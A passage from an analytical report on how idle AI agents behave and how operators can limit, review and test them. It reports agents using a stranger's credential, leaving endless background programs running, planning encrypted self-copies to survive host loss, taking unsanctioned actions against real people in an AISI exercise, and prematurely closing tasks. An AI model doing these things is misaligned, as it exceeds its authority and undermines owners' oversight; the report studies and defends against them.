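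The theory would not have predicted much acquisition here. In the model by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, being ready for later tasks loses its value as the expected wait grows without limit. An agent told that it has no external task, with no sign that one is coming, has little reason to prepare. The result also comes from six models released between April and August 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

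### What changed when OpenLife removed the default instructions

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave idle agents far more to work with: persistent memory, internet access, payment tools and accounts on real websites. The researchers study artificial life, the attempt to reproduce features of living things in machines. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks in spring 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the smaller Gemma 4.

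Masumori and colleagues built OpenLife on OpenClaw. They report that OpenClaw's default instructions presented the agent as a personal assistant, kept it silent when idle, and told it "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, they removed all of this. They told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world" and relabelled the speakers in the agents' transcripts from Assistant and User to Self and Other.

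To measure the effect, they sorted about 10,500 chat messages into reactions and spontaneous messages. A message counted as a reaction if a person or another agent had written something in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Few messages were spontaneous before the change, but the share rose steeply afterwards until most were. The researchers chart this rise but don't give a single figure for it.

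This is the best available evidence that default instructions keep idle agents quiet, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers changed many things during the deployment and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects. The 15-minute cutoff also counts slow replies as spontaneous messages. Finally, the agents talked more on their own initiative after the team removed a clause against acquiring resources, but the chart measures only messages, so it does not show whether they acquired more.

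The agents started with a fixed balance of $600. The software deducted the cost of every model call and treated an empty account as the agent's death. No agent earned enough to keep going, so on 9 May the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The total number of messages then fell, but the spontaneous share stayed high. On day 85, an agent called sami became the first to earn income on its own, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays it had compiled and published.

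An early heartbeat interval of five minutes caused dozens of wake-ups a night, each costing a few cents. Most of the daily budget went on starting the model only for it to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

Much of what the agents produced resembled the projects in Szeider's experiment. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, another turned artificial-life models into text animations, and sami wrote a blog and a small game. Nobody assigned this work, so it counts as idle behaviour. The agents' attempts to earn money are harder to interpret. Nobody told an agent to sell a book, but the researchers had designed the system so that an agent without money would stop running. An ordinary assistant has no such reason to seek income, because its owner pays its running costs whether or not it earns anything.

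### How much of the autonomy came from people

OpenClaw agents were much more passive in another study. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six of them in February 2026, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access, and most of the usual tool restrictions were off. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

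People started most of what the agents did. An agent setting up an email account, for example, could have written the remaining steps into its heartbeat checklist and worked through them over several wake-ups, but the agents did this very rarely or never. Instead, they asked their owners for detailed instructions. Even an agent called Ash did so, though it had been told to act autonomously.

Faulty software explains part of this. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run until the team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February. But even after the upgrade, the researchers did not see agents plan their own work this way without explicit instructions. In the web version of the study, Shapira and colleagues add that agents rarely created scheduled jobs during the two weeks unless the owner told them to.

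The team also had a false alarm when two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation. Their owner panicked and took one offline, but a user had in fact been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. One of them asked two agents to answer each other's messages, always adding a further question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which they had not been asked to do. The exchange was an assigned task with no end, so it is not idle behaviour. If the two counts are comparable, it used fewer tokens than OpenClaw's estimate for one wake-up with a full history.

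When asked to monitor a file, the agent Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, reported that the set-up was complete and moved on. The programs began as part of a task but would still be running when Ash was idle. An owner who found them later could easily think Ash had started them unasked.

### Idle instructions from an outside server

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. An owner installs it as an add-on to OpenClaw, and the add-on adds a line to the agent's heartbeat checklist. From then on, the agent downloads instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows them. On a typical visit, the agent reads the feed and may comment or post.

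The owner assigns nothing for any particular visit, so these agents are idle in the sense used here. But Moltbook, not the agents, decides how they spend the time, and it can replace the file at any point without the owner seeing the new version.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days for *Form Without Function*. They also used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare activity before and after each change. The table gives four of the six changes they found.

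| Change | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's first day (8 February) | Actions per new agent | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community (14 February) | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| Puzzles to verify posts, and looser rules on following other agents (25 February) | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| New heartbeat checklist (about 1 March) | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

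Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change what agents do and soft guidance does not, but their data support this less clearly than they suggest. The 8 February limits allowed a new agent three posts and 20 comments on its first day. Average posts fell only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.57, and stayed above the limit. Other actions, mostly comments, fell from about 29 to 0.4, although the limit allowed 20 comments. Something other than the limit must have caused much of that fall. For example, comments across the whole network collapsed a few days later, while new agents were arriving in large numbers.

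The number of posts halved in March after Moltbook added "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" to the checklist, even though this was guidance and not a limit. Instructions seem to have an effect when they are in the checklist, which the agent works through at each visit. Advice to upvote good posts had been in a separate reference file for weeks with no visible effect. After Moltbook moved it into the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, a small change in the expected direction. The March evidence is also limited, because there were only four days of data after the change and posting had more than doubled just before it.

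The checklist also helps explain why more than 91% of the agents that posted never went back to their own threads, since no step told them to check for replies until March. Other habits, such as flattering other agents and using the same vocabulary everywhere, did not change with any of the instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the underlying models.

Some of the apparent agents may have been people dictating posts. Lewis (2026) examined Moltbook's first twelve days in *Autoreflection* and identified three agents whose machine signatures, in Lewis's view, rule out dictation. This establishes that some of the activity was genuine, but three cases cannot show how much. Lewis also describes agents turning ideas from human scholarship into procedures for checking new tools and authenticating their own memories. If the agents actually used these procedures, this would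 be the closest thing to preparation in the Moltbook evidence.

### Failing to wait and failing to act

Two benchmarks test how well agents handle periods when there is nothing useful to do. In both, the agent has an assigned task throughout, so the results apply to idle time only by analogy.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 monitoring tasks on imitation websites. An agent may have to watch a share price and report when it reaches $520, or apply for a job as soon as a suitable one appears. Reloading the page does not make these events happen sooner. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the test ends.

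Maldaner and colleagues compared two ways of waiting. With the first tool, the agent paused for a fixed time and then checked the page again. With the second, ordinary software checked the page every second and called the model only when something had changed. The table shows their results for GPT-5.4.

| | Fixed pauses | Waiting for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a task lasting up to 10 minutes | $1.17 | $0.23 |
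| Median cost of a task lasting up to 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Tasks completed out of 100, at up to 40 minutes | 56 | 69 |

GPT-5.4 with fixed pauses passed only 70% of the tasks in which nothing happens, while every other combination of model and tool passed at least 95%. In the logs, the model reported that it had checked, found nothing and stopped, even though its job was to keep watching. It waited well when it had a better tool, so the failure depended on the tool as well as the model.

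A heartbeat works much like the fixed pause, since it starts the model whether or not anything has changed. The comparison suggests that owners could save money by using simple software to start the model only when there is something to look at. Maldaner and colleagues did not test whether a model that closes a task too early will also look for unnecessary work when idle.

One model in *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) failed in the opposite way. *CoffeeBench* put each model in charge of a coffee-roasting business for 90 simulated days, buying beans from farmers and selling roasted coffee to retailers. Other language models played the farmers and retailers. Five of the seven models tested did something every day, but Claude Haiku 4.5 spent an average of 40 days doing nothing except moving on to the next day, and lost $630.

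Its reasoning remained coherent while this happened. In one run it wrote on day 26 that the business was "operating at peak efficiency" and set out its plans for the remaining 64 days. It then kept waiting until the simulation ended, without answering messages or making trades. The same behavior began on day 25 of another run and day 66 of the third. Sugiura and colleagues call this idle-drift. They do not know the cause, but suggest that the long history of the run or an exaggerated concern about using up tokens may have contributed.

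The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' reasoning to save money, which may also have played a part. In a revised version of the benchmark, the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 earned $5,040 at its highest effort setting. At its lowest, it took about a quarter as many actions and lost $543. Owners also want to limit the cost of frequent wake-ups, so an idle agent may well run at its lowest effort setting.

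An owner who reads a plan in an agent's notes, whether useful or harmful, therefore cannot assume that the agent will carry it out.

### Resources that agents gained

Agents in these studies gained few of their resources both during idle time and without being asked. The table separates the cases.

| What the agent gained | Study | Was it idle? | Did anyone ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools and sensors | Masumori and colleagues | Yes | Agents often requested them and people agreed |
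| $5 for a book of essays | Masumori and colleagues | Yes | No, but the agent needed income to keep running |
| A credential from a stranger | Masumori and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Background programs with no end | Shapira and colleagues | No | A user asked for monitoring |

The clearest case is the credential that one of the OpenLife agents accepted in an unsolicited message and used before checking whether the sender was legitimate. By the questions in the previous section, this is acquisition, because it widened the agent's access without the owner's authority. However, it looks more like gullibility than ambition, since somebody offered the access and the agent had not gone looking for it. The agents later began recording how far they trusted each contact.

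Asking for tools is a more orderly way to acquire them. The OpenLife agents asked repeatedly, and the researchers often agreed. Szeider's agents, by contrast, could message an operator but never asked for more capabilities. The two groups differed in their models, instructions, tools and running time, so it is unclear which difference mattered, but Szeider's finding does not hold for all idle agents.

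The OpenLife agents also planned how to survive the loss of a machine. If the group agreed that one agent's host had failed, an encrypted copy of that agent could move elsewhere. Carrying out this plan would count as acquisition. The agents developed this and several other schemes in a project that encouraged them to persist.

Masumori and colleagues write that they have not seen their agents pursue "resource capture" or try to escape containment. They caution that this doesn't guarantee safety, because people controlled the agents' budgets and could stop any of them. They also cite earlier work by two of the team, in which agents in a simulated world with scarce resources sometimes attacked competitors instead of carrying out their task. That result shows that scarcity can override an assigned task, but it doesn't show what agents do without one.

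The revised *CoffeeBench* lets agents buy extra capacity with a command that upgrades the roaster. Eight models played three 90-day runs each, and the command was used only once across all 24 runs. This is weak evidence about whether models seek extra capacity, because the agents were on a task and the upgrade may have been poor value. But it does not suggest that these models buy extra capacity whenever they can.

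None of these studies gives a rate for commercial products such as OpenAI's dots, whose owners give them real assignments and whose developers train and monitor them differently.

### Which predictions remain untested

According to the earlier calculation, an agent would shift towards general-purpose resources as its future tasks became harder to predict. Testing this would require comparing agents that expect predictable tasks with agents that expect unpredictable ones. None of these studies made that comparison. Szeider's agents had no tasks to expect, Moltbook's had a checklist, and OpenLife's had a budget to maintain.

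OpenLife comes closest, because its agents sought money and new tools, which are both general-purpose resources. But an agent that stops when its money runs out needs money even if it can predict its next task perfectly, so the same behaviour would appear whether or not the forecast played any part.

The prediction that agents will keep too much when keeping it has no downside for them has slightly more support, because Ash's endless background programs fit it. They also fit the simpler explanation that Ash did what the user asked and never considered when to stop. To tell these apart, someone would have to give the agent a downside to keeping things and see whether it cleaned up.

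Another prediction was that spare resources become more useful as agents become more skilled. Masumori and colleagues observe that their models are good at solving problems they are given, but much weaker at finding problems whose solutions would help them keep going. The agents' low earnings may therefore reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of interest. If so, a better model could acquire more resources under the same instructions. Neither OpenLife nor Szeider's experiment compared older models with newer ones.

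It is also unknown whether idle agents create demand for work they have already prepared. OpenLife's agents proposed changes to their own infrastructure and people adopted some of the proposals, so the agents could influence what happened next. But nobody recorded whether an agent had prepared for a change before proposing it.

In all the idle studies, the agents mostly did what the text in front of them described. Szeider's agents had instructions about exploration, and they explored. OpenLife's had instructions about artificial life, and they wrote essays about survival and tried to earn a living. Moltbook's were instructed to visit and take part, and they posted. Models differed in how they did this, as with o3 and Opus, but the instructions explain each of these results better than a forecast of future tasks does. For now, an owner who wants to predict an idle agent's behaviour will probably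 learn more from reading its heartbeat checklist, including anything the agent downloads as part of it, than from calculating what the agent ought to prepare.

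## Setting limits on idle time

An operator has to decide how much initiative an agent may take while idle, then set limits that still hold if the agent makes a bad choice. Idle agents have so far mostly done what their instructions described, so the decision about initiative probably affects their everyday behavior more than the limits do. The limits matter when the model misreads its instructions or someone has changed those instructions.

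### Four levels of initiative

| What the agent may do when idle | What the owner gives up by stopping at this level | What the owner avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it ends with its task | All preparation, including notes on the owner's preferences | Anything building up between tasks |
| Chores on a fixed list | Help that nobody thought to ask for | An agent that looks for its own work |
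| Read-only research, with suggestions | The time it takes to approve and carry out each suggestion | Unwanted purchases, messages and changes |
| Any action within its scope | Only help that would need wider permissions | Only actions outside that scope |

Shutting down an agent when its task ends is a sensible choice for many owners. Suppose the guesthouse agent gets six requests a day and preparation saves the owner 30 seconds on each. That saves 3 minutes a day, so if the owner spends longer than that checking what the agent did overnight, idle time takes more time than it saves. The owner can keep some of the benefit of preparation by writing the house rules in a file that each new agent reads. The operator should delete the machine as well as stop the model, because background programs like the ones Ash started could otherwise keep running.

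A fixed list suits recurring chores, and ordinary software can often do part of the work. *Fix the Code* recommends leaving regular checks to simple scheduled programs and calling the model only when something unusual turns up. The list protects the owner only if the agent can't edit it.

OpenAI's dots use the third level for their background research. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that they can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. Read-only access prevents most accidents, but a web search for a guest's name and arrival date still discloses both to the search company, and an email the agent reads may contain instructions from a stranger.

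At the fourth level, the risk depends on how the operator set the scope. Permission to send email is fairly safe when the owner has just asked for a reply to a particular guest, but it is much broader when the agent chooses the recipient, subject and time. Read-only research looks like the best starting point for most owners because it keeps much of the benefit of preparation while a person still makes every outside change.

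### When to interrupt

An agent that only makes suggestions can still waste its owner's time. It should send an unprompted message only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. Let p be the probability that the owner wants the help, B the time it saves if so, and C the time it wastes if not. The message is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

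If a useful message saves the owner 5 minutes and a useless one wastes 2, the agent should send a message only when the probability that it will be useful is above 2/7, or about 0.29. The same rule applies to actions. Suppose cancelling an unwanted booking saves the owner 5 minutes, but repairing a mistaken cancellation takes 95. The agent should then cancel only when the probability that the owner doesn't want the booking is above 0.95, so it may be confident enough to suggest cancelling but not to do it.

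*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge p. The researchers recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students. About a quarter of the events involved a language model, which the researchers took as a sign that the person wanted help. They then gave other models the previous five minutes of activity and asked whether the person needed help now.

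DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved the 64.4% accuracy mentioned earlier, the highest from prompting alone. It offered help at 81.1% of the moments when people wanted it, and 60.8% of its offers were correct. Together these figures imply that it also offered help at about 52% of the moments when nobody wanted it.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a heartbeat. People in the test wanted help at half of the moments, but an owner may want it at only one wake-up in twenty. At that rate, a model with the same error rates would send about 2 useful messages and 24 useless ones over 48 wake-ups a day. With the 5-minute benefit and 2-minute loss above, its messages would save time overall only if the owner wanted help at more than about a fifth of wake-ups.

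Real agents may do better than this. Tang and colleagues deliberately tested difficult moments and left out easy ones, such as periods of inactivity. They also tested older models, including GPT-4o-mini, and Anthropic describes the latest models as more reliable at checking in at the right times. But if the owner rarely wants a message, even a much better model will send mostly useless ones.

Examples from real people helped more than prompting techniques. When Tang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 741 real examples, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 74.0%, compared with 62.1% for the same number of invented examples. An owner's record of accepted and rejected suggestions may therefore be valuable. Asking models to reason step by step had mixed results, partly because the models tended to raise hypothetical future problems instead of assessing what the person needed then.

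Deciding what help to offer was harder than deciding when to offer it. No prompted model identified the right kind of help, such as finding information or writing code, in more than 40% of cases.

Requests also came in bursts, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. An evenly spaced heartbeat fits that pattern badly, because most of its wake-ups fall in the long gaps.

Agents can also wait too long. Each scenario in *HALO* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that offer help unasked, must include a point when acting would be too early and a later point when it would be too late. An agent that stayed silent to avoid false alarms would fail by letting the later point pass.

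An operator can reduce the time lost to interruptions without improving the model. If the agent saves its suggestions for a daily digest and each useless one wastes only half a minute, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.29 to 0.09. Only urgent matters then need a separate message. According to *Fix the Code*, Codex's instructions for Persistent mode include the similar principle that a timed wake-up is not by itself a reason to send a message.

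### Limits on access, spending and holdings

An agent that is allowed to send email while it helps its owner can have narrower permissions for runs that its owner didn't start. The software that launches each run detects whether a person, a timer or an outside event triggered it, so it can give the agent different logins in each case. This prevents the agent from using the permissions it has for assigned tasks on work that it chose itself. It fails if the agent still has a login open from an assigned task, or if the software treats a stranger's message as a request from the owner.

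Borrowed logins cause a related problem. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent working in the chat program Slack usually relies on a shared connection, because Slack cannot pause the run while each person logs in. When a timer starts an agent at night, nobody is there to log in either, so the agent's access depends on connections somebody left in place, perhaps for a different purpose. OpenAI's protections for the persistent agents it runs itself include "agent identity". An operator can give an agent with its own identity fewer permissions than its owner has.

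A spending cap limits the damage from any mistake that costs money, including an endless loop. Codex's instructions forbid the agent to end a job early when a user has asked for ongoing monitoring, so without a cap, the job's cost has no upper limit.

Caps on single purchases are weak because small purchases add up. An agent allowed to spend $20 each time it wakes could spend $960 a day if it wakes every half hour, so the operator also needs daily and monthly limits. Each agent should have its own limit as well. In April 2026, OpenAI let administrators cap spending for a whole workspace or for a role, but not for one workspace agent, so a single overspending agent could use up the allowance it shares with others.

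A spending cap won't stop an agent from accumulating notes, logins and permissions, because they cost almost nothing to keep. The operator has to limit their number directly. OpenAI limits the number of agents in organisations this way, by letting each member create only one personal dot, according to its *Getting started with your dot*.

Expiry dates stop gradual accumulation. A result from queueing theory called Little's law gives the long-run average:

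number held = number acquired per day × days each one is kept

If an agent opens one login a night and each expires after a week, the number of open logins levels off at seven instead of growing all year. Expiry doesn't work if the agent can renew everything it holds each time it runs, so the operator should measure the time limit from when the agent first acquired the resource and require approval for renewals. The system that provides the resource should enforce the expiry date, because an agent may misread or lose its own reminder to cancel a subscription.

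A ban on creating accounts or extending permissions covers the clearest kinds of acquisition, but it should also forbid accepting access from others, since an OpenLife agent used a credential that arrived in a stranger's message. The ban also doesn't restrict the use of existing accounts. If an agent can already use its owner's 80 saved logins, for example, banning new accounts does little to limit its access. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by December 2026, dots could sign in to websites using ChatGPT's own password manager.

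Operators can also restrict the details of an action instead of forbidding it. Workspace agents let administrators limit the values that an app will accept. A firm might let an agent send email only to addresses inside the company, so that a badly chosen message doesn't reach outsiders.

The remaining limit requires the agent to get a person's approval before making lasting changes, meaning those whose effects continue after the wake-up ends, such as sending a message, changing a calendar entry or starting a free trial that turns into a subscription. Approval can catch problems that no one wrote a rule for, but only if the person reads the request.

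### Why people stop reading approval requests

*Approval fatigue* happens when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best measurements come from Claude Code, which in manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

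Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers completed coding tasks, according to *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with one for an obviously dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

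The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

Requiring a person's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the number of commands blocked only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just 6 that auto mode missed. The testers had less at stake than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap between auto mode and the testers is large enough that an operator shouldn't rely on a person to approve a stream of small requests.

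According to 华尔街见闻, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Of the users with such rules, 5% approved every command, and another 43% approved programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything.

People rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections must have been about quality or taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people were reading the plans. An idle agent should therefore present a few complete proposals, each with a purpose, a cost and an end date, instead of asking about every step.

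### Instructions and enforced checks

A model acts by writing a request to use a tool, and other software carries the request out. An instruction is text in the model's input that makes some requests less likely. An enforced check is software that inspects the model's requests and blocks any that break a rule. The products use both, as well as second models that review requests.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
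|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's clause against seeking resources | Instruction | Anyone who edits the instructions can remove it |
| "Persistence does not broaden that scope" in Codex | Instruction | The model has to follow it and to know its scope |
| Custom Rules for dots | Preferences that the user sets | The user has to foresee the problem |
| Separate check before dots act | Review before the action | The reviewer can make mistakes |
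| Codex's sandbox | Software boundary | Actions inside it get no review |

An instruction works only if the model follows it every time, so it is weaker than a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a spending limit at the bank. If a model follows a rule 99.9% of the time and makes 500 relevant requests a day, it will break the rule about once every two days. The model's input also includes emails, web pages and old notes, any of which may contradict its instructions. Instructions are easy to remove, too. OpenLife deleted OpenClaw's clause along with the rest of its default instructions.

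Developers also train models on general rules of behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives very high priority to not seeking power in unauthorised ways. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from accumulating computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves. Read narrowly, OpenAI's rule might not cover an idle agent that saves a spare login for its next task, because the agent is collecting the login as a means. Anthropic's rule depends on what counts as authorised, which the operator still has to decide.

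Instructions are still useful because they can cover situations that nobody listed. A check catches only actions that its designer anticipated and that go through it. For example, an operator might put a strict limit on the guesthouse agent's payment tool, then give the agent a browser with a saved credit card. The agent could then pay through the browser, where the limit doesn't apply. A limit on the card itself would cover both routes.

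A review by a second model falls between the two. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the one that OpenAI built for Codex. The main agent works freely in a sandbox. When it needs to act outside it, a separate agent considers the user's intentions, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses the action. OpenAI separated the roles because an agent trying to finish a task may treat approval as another obstacle.

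Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Instead, the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other 3.

In tests with invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions where the agent had gone too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. At that rate, if an idle agent proposed one such action a week, the reviewer would let about five a year through. Trębacz and colleagues write that the system does not guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions.

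The review system also needs changes for idle time. It approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them, but when an agent is idle, there is no request to check its actions against. The operator should give the reviewer the written idle-time policy and tell it to refuse anything the policy doesn't mention. Actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, so an agent could fill its workspace with programs and notes without triggering a review. To prevent this, the operator has to limit storage and running time.

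The read-only limit on dots is stronger if OpenAI enforces it through the dot's connection to an app, so that a mistaken attempt to write fails, than if the connection allows writing and the dot is only instructed not to. An owner who is unsure which applies can connect the app with read-only access, if the app offers it.

### A sample policy for an office assistant

The policy below is for an invented accounting firm with 12 employees. The firm's AI assistant answers questions, books meeting rooms and sends emails when someone asks. The office manager is responsible for the assistant and wants some help from it between tasks, without it doing anything unexpected. The policy allows chores and read-only research. Its numbers are untested starting points.

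| Subject | Rule in idle time | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-ups | Hourly from 8:00 to 17:00 on working days, so 10 a day | A timer that the agent cannot change |
| Chores | Look for clashes in the next two days' calendar; list client emails unanswered for two days | A task list that the agent cannot edit |
| Research | Read the calendar, shared mailbox and documents, and 20 approved websites | A read-only login and a list of allowed sites |
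| Computing | 30,000 tokens and 10 minutes per wake-up; 200,000 tokens a day; one sandbox and no copies | The software that starts the model |
| Money | None | No access to a card or saved payment details |
| Holdings | At most 10 drafts, each kept for 3 days, and 40 notes, each kept for 30 | A folder that deletes old files and refuses extra ones |
| Logins | Closed after every wake-up | Credentials that expire after 15 minutes |
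| Accounts and permissions | The agent may not create, accept or extend any | A separate idle-time login with no access to saved passwords |
| Messages | One digest to the office manager at 16:00 with up to three suggestions, plus one urgent message a day | An outbox that blocks anything else |
| Approvals | Up to two requests a day, in the digest; no answer within one working day means no | A form that only the office manager can approve |
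| Refused actions | Three refusals end the wake-up | The software that runs the tools |
| Review | 15 minutes every Monday, comparing what the agent holds with last week's list | A timer that stops unless the office manager renews it |

If the policy file is missing or unreadable, the agent should not wake up. Under OpenClaw's May 2026 default, by contrast, a missing checklist left the decision to the model.

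The daily token limit is less than ten times the limit for one wake-up, so the agent can occasionally read something long, but not every hour. If the agent regularly reaches the daily limit, the office manager should find out why before raising it.

At two approval requests a day, or ten a week, the office manager would take five weeks to see the 50 requests that Anthropic's testers saw in one long session. Each request must state a purpose, a price and an end date. If a useful suggestion saves 10 minutes and a useless one takes 1 minute to read, the agent should include a suggestion in the digest when it is at least 9% likely to be useful. For an urgent message that wastes 5 minutes when it is wrong, the threshold is 33%.

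The limits on drafts should rarely matter. An agent that writes two drafts a day will hold about six at a time, since each lasts three days. If it reaches ten, it is writing more than expected. Notes may record facts but can never grant permissions, so a muddled note that "the manager approves refunds" would not change what the tools allow.

Suppose the firm gets its first client who writes in Portuguese. During a wake-up, the agent concludes that a paid translation service would help. It cannot open an account, so it uses the digest to request a subscription that costs $15 a month and ends on 31 January. If the office manager agrees, a person opens the account and lets the agent use it only during assigned tasks. If nobody answers, the request lapses, and the agent may repeat it only if another message arrives in Portuguese.

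A stranger posing as a client emails the shared mailbox and asks the firm to send last year's accounts to a new address. The agent may read the message and draft a reply, but it may not send anything outside the firm while idle. The office manager sees the draft in the digest and can phone the real client.

The policy can also delay the agent's response to urgent messages. If a client writes at 17:30 on Friday to cancel a meeting at 8:00 on Monday, the agent will not see the message until the meeting is due to start. If this happens often, an office manager could add one wake-up on Sunday evening and leave the other limits unchanged.

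## Testing and monitoring idle behaviour

The numbers in the accounting firm's policy are guesses until someone has watched an agent work under them. The firm can do this before deploying the agent, in a copy of the office where mistakes do no harm. After deployment, it can keep checking what the agent has gathered.

### A test with no task

The tester runs the agent with its real tools, instructions and timer in an isolated copy of its work environment. The mailbox, calendar and payment service are simulated, and a firewall that the agent cannot access blocks all other connections. The tester then assigns no tasks and lets the timer run for several simulated weeks.

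In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during a cybersecurity exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 such actions, some against real people and organisations. These agents had an assigned task, but internet access would expose outsiders to an idle agent too. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. To keep one run from affecting the next, the tester should reset the whole workplace after each run.

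Testing the earlier prediction about general-purpose resources means varying three things.

| What the tester varies | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | 90% of past requests were for meeting rooms | Twenty kinds of request were equally common |
| Holding cost | Nothing | A charge to a budget that the agent can see |
| Spare resources | A shared pool has unused sandboxes | The pool is empty |

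This gives eight combinations. The agent bases its forecast on its notes and old emails, so the tester has to write two sets of these. Both sets should contain the same number of requests, because a general-purpose resource is also more useful when a task of any kind is more likely to arrive.

In every run, the agent can prepare a list of free meeting rooms, which helps with one kind of request. When the pool has spare sandboxes, the agent can also start an extra one, which helps with nearly all requests. The policy should allow both actions, because otherwise the test will mostly measure obedience. In a separate set of runs, testers can forbid the extra sandbox and count how often the agent starts one anyway.

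*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the closest published precedent for such a test. It tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, and changed one condition at a time. Software scored each run from the final state of the files and accounts, not from the model's explanation. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs.

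Two of the conditions allowed the shortcut, but it was useful in only one of them. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it was useful and in less than 1% when it was not. An idle test can include the same control by offering a sandbox that cannot run any of the office's programs. If the agent takes that sandbox as often as one that can run them, it isn't preparing for anything.

The tester must also show that the test can detect acquisition. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux machine and looked for unnecessary power-seeking. To check their automated judge, they explicitly instructed one model to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This shows only that the judge could recognise blatant cases. For an idle test, the tester could also hide an unauthorised scheduled job in the workplace and see whether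 the test finds it.

Azarm and colleagues compared what an agent took with the minimum its task required. An idle agent has no task, so testers have to compare what it took with what its owner authorised. In the researchers' runs, the models could see the names of upcoming tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would finish one task and start the next before anyone assigned it, guessing from the name what the work involved. The researchers attributed this to hallucination, not power-seeking. A model can use a visible queue to predict upcoming work, but it may also mistake the queue for permission to start, so testers should leave queues out or vary them separately.

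### Which results would support the prediction

Suppose the tester runs each of the eight combinations 60 times. The pool has spare sandboxes in 240 of these runs, 120 with each history. If the agent starts an extra sandbox in 60% of the runs with the unpredictable history and 40% of those with the predictable one, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32 points, which would support the prediction.

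The evidence would be stronger if the agent also made fewer lists of free rooms when requests were unpredictable, because an agent that prepares more of everything has become busier without shifting from one kind of resource to the other. Charging for sandboxes should make the agent start fewer of them. If the pool of sandboxes is empty, an agent that tries to open an account with an outside provider shows a much stronger tendency to acquire resources than one that gives up.

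If the two figures were 42% and 40%, the interval would run from about −10 to +14 points, and the result would be inconclusive. To rule out a shift of more than about 5 points in either direction, the tester would need around 740 runs with each history and an observed difference close to zero. That result would mean the prediction had failed for this agent under these instructions. Since instructions explained most of what earlier idle agents did, the tester should repeat the runs with the heartbeat worded differently before drawing a wider conclusion.

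### How little a clean record proves

A different use of the test is to estimate how often an agent acquires something without authority. Suppose it never does so in n independent wake-ups. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

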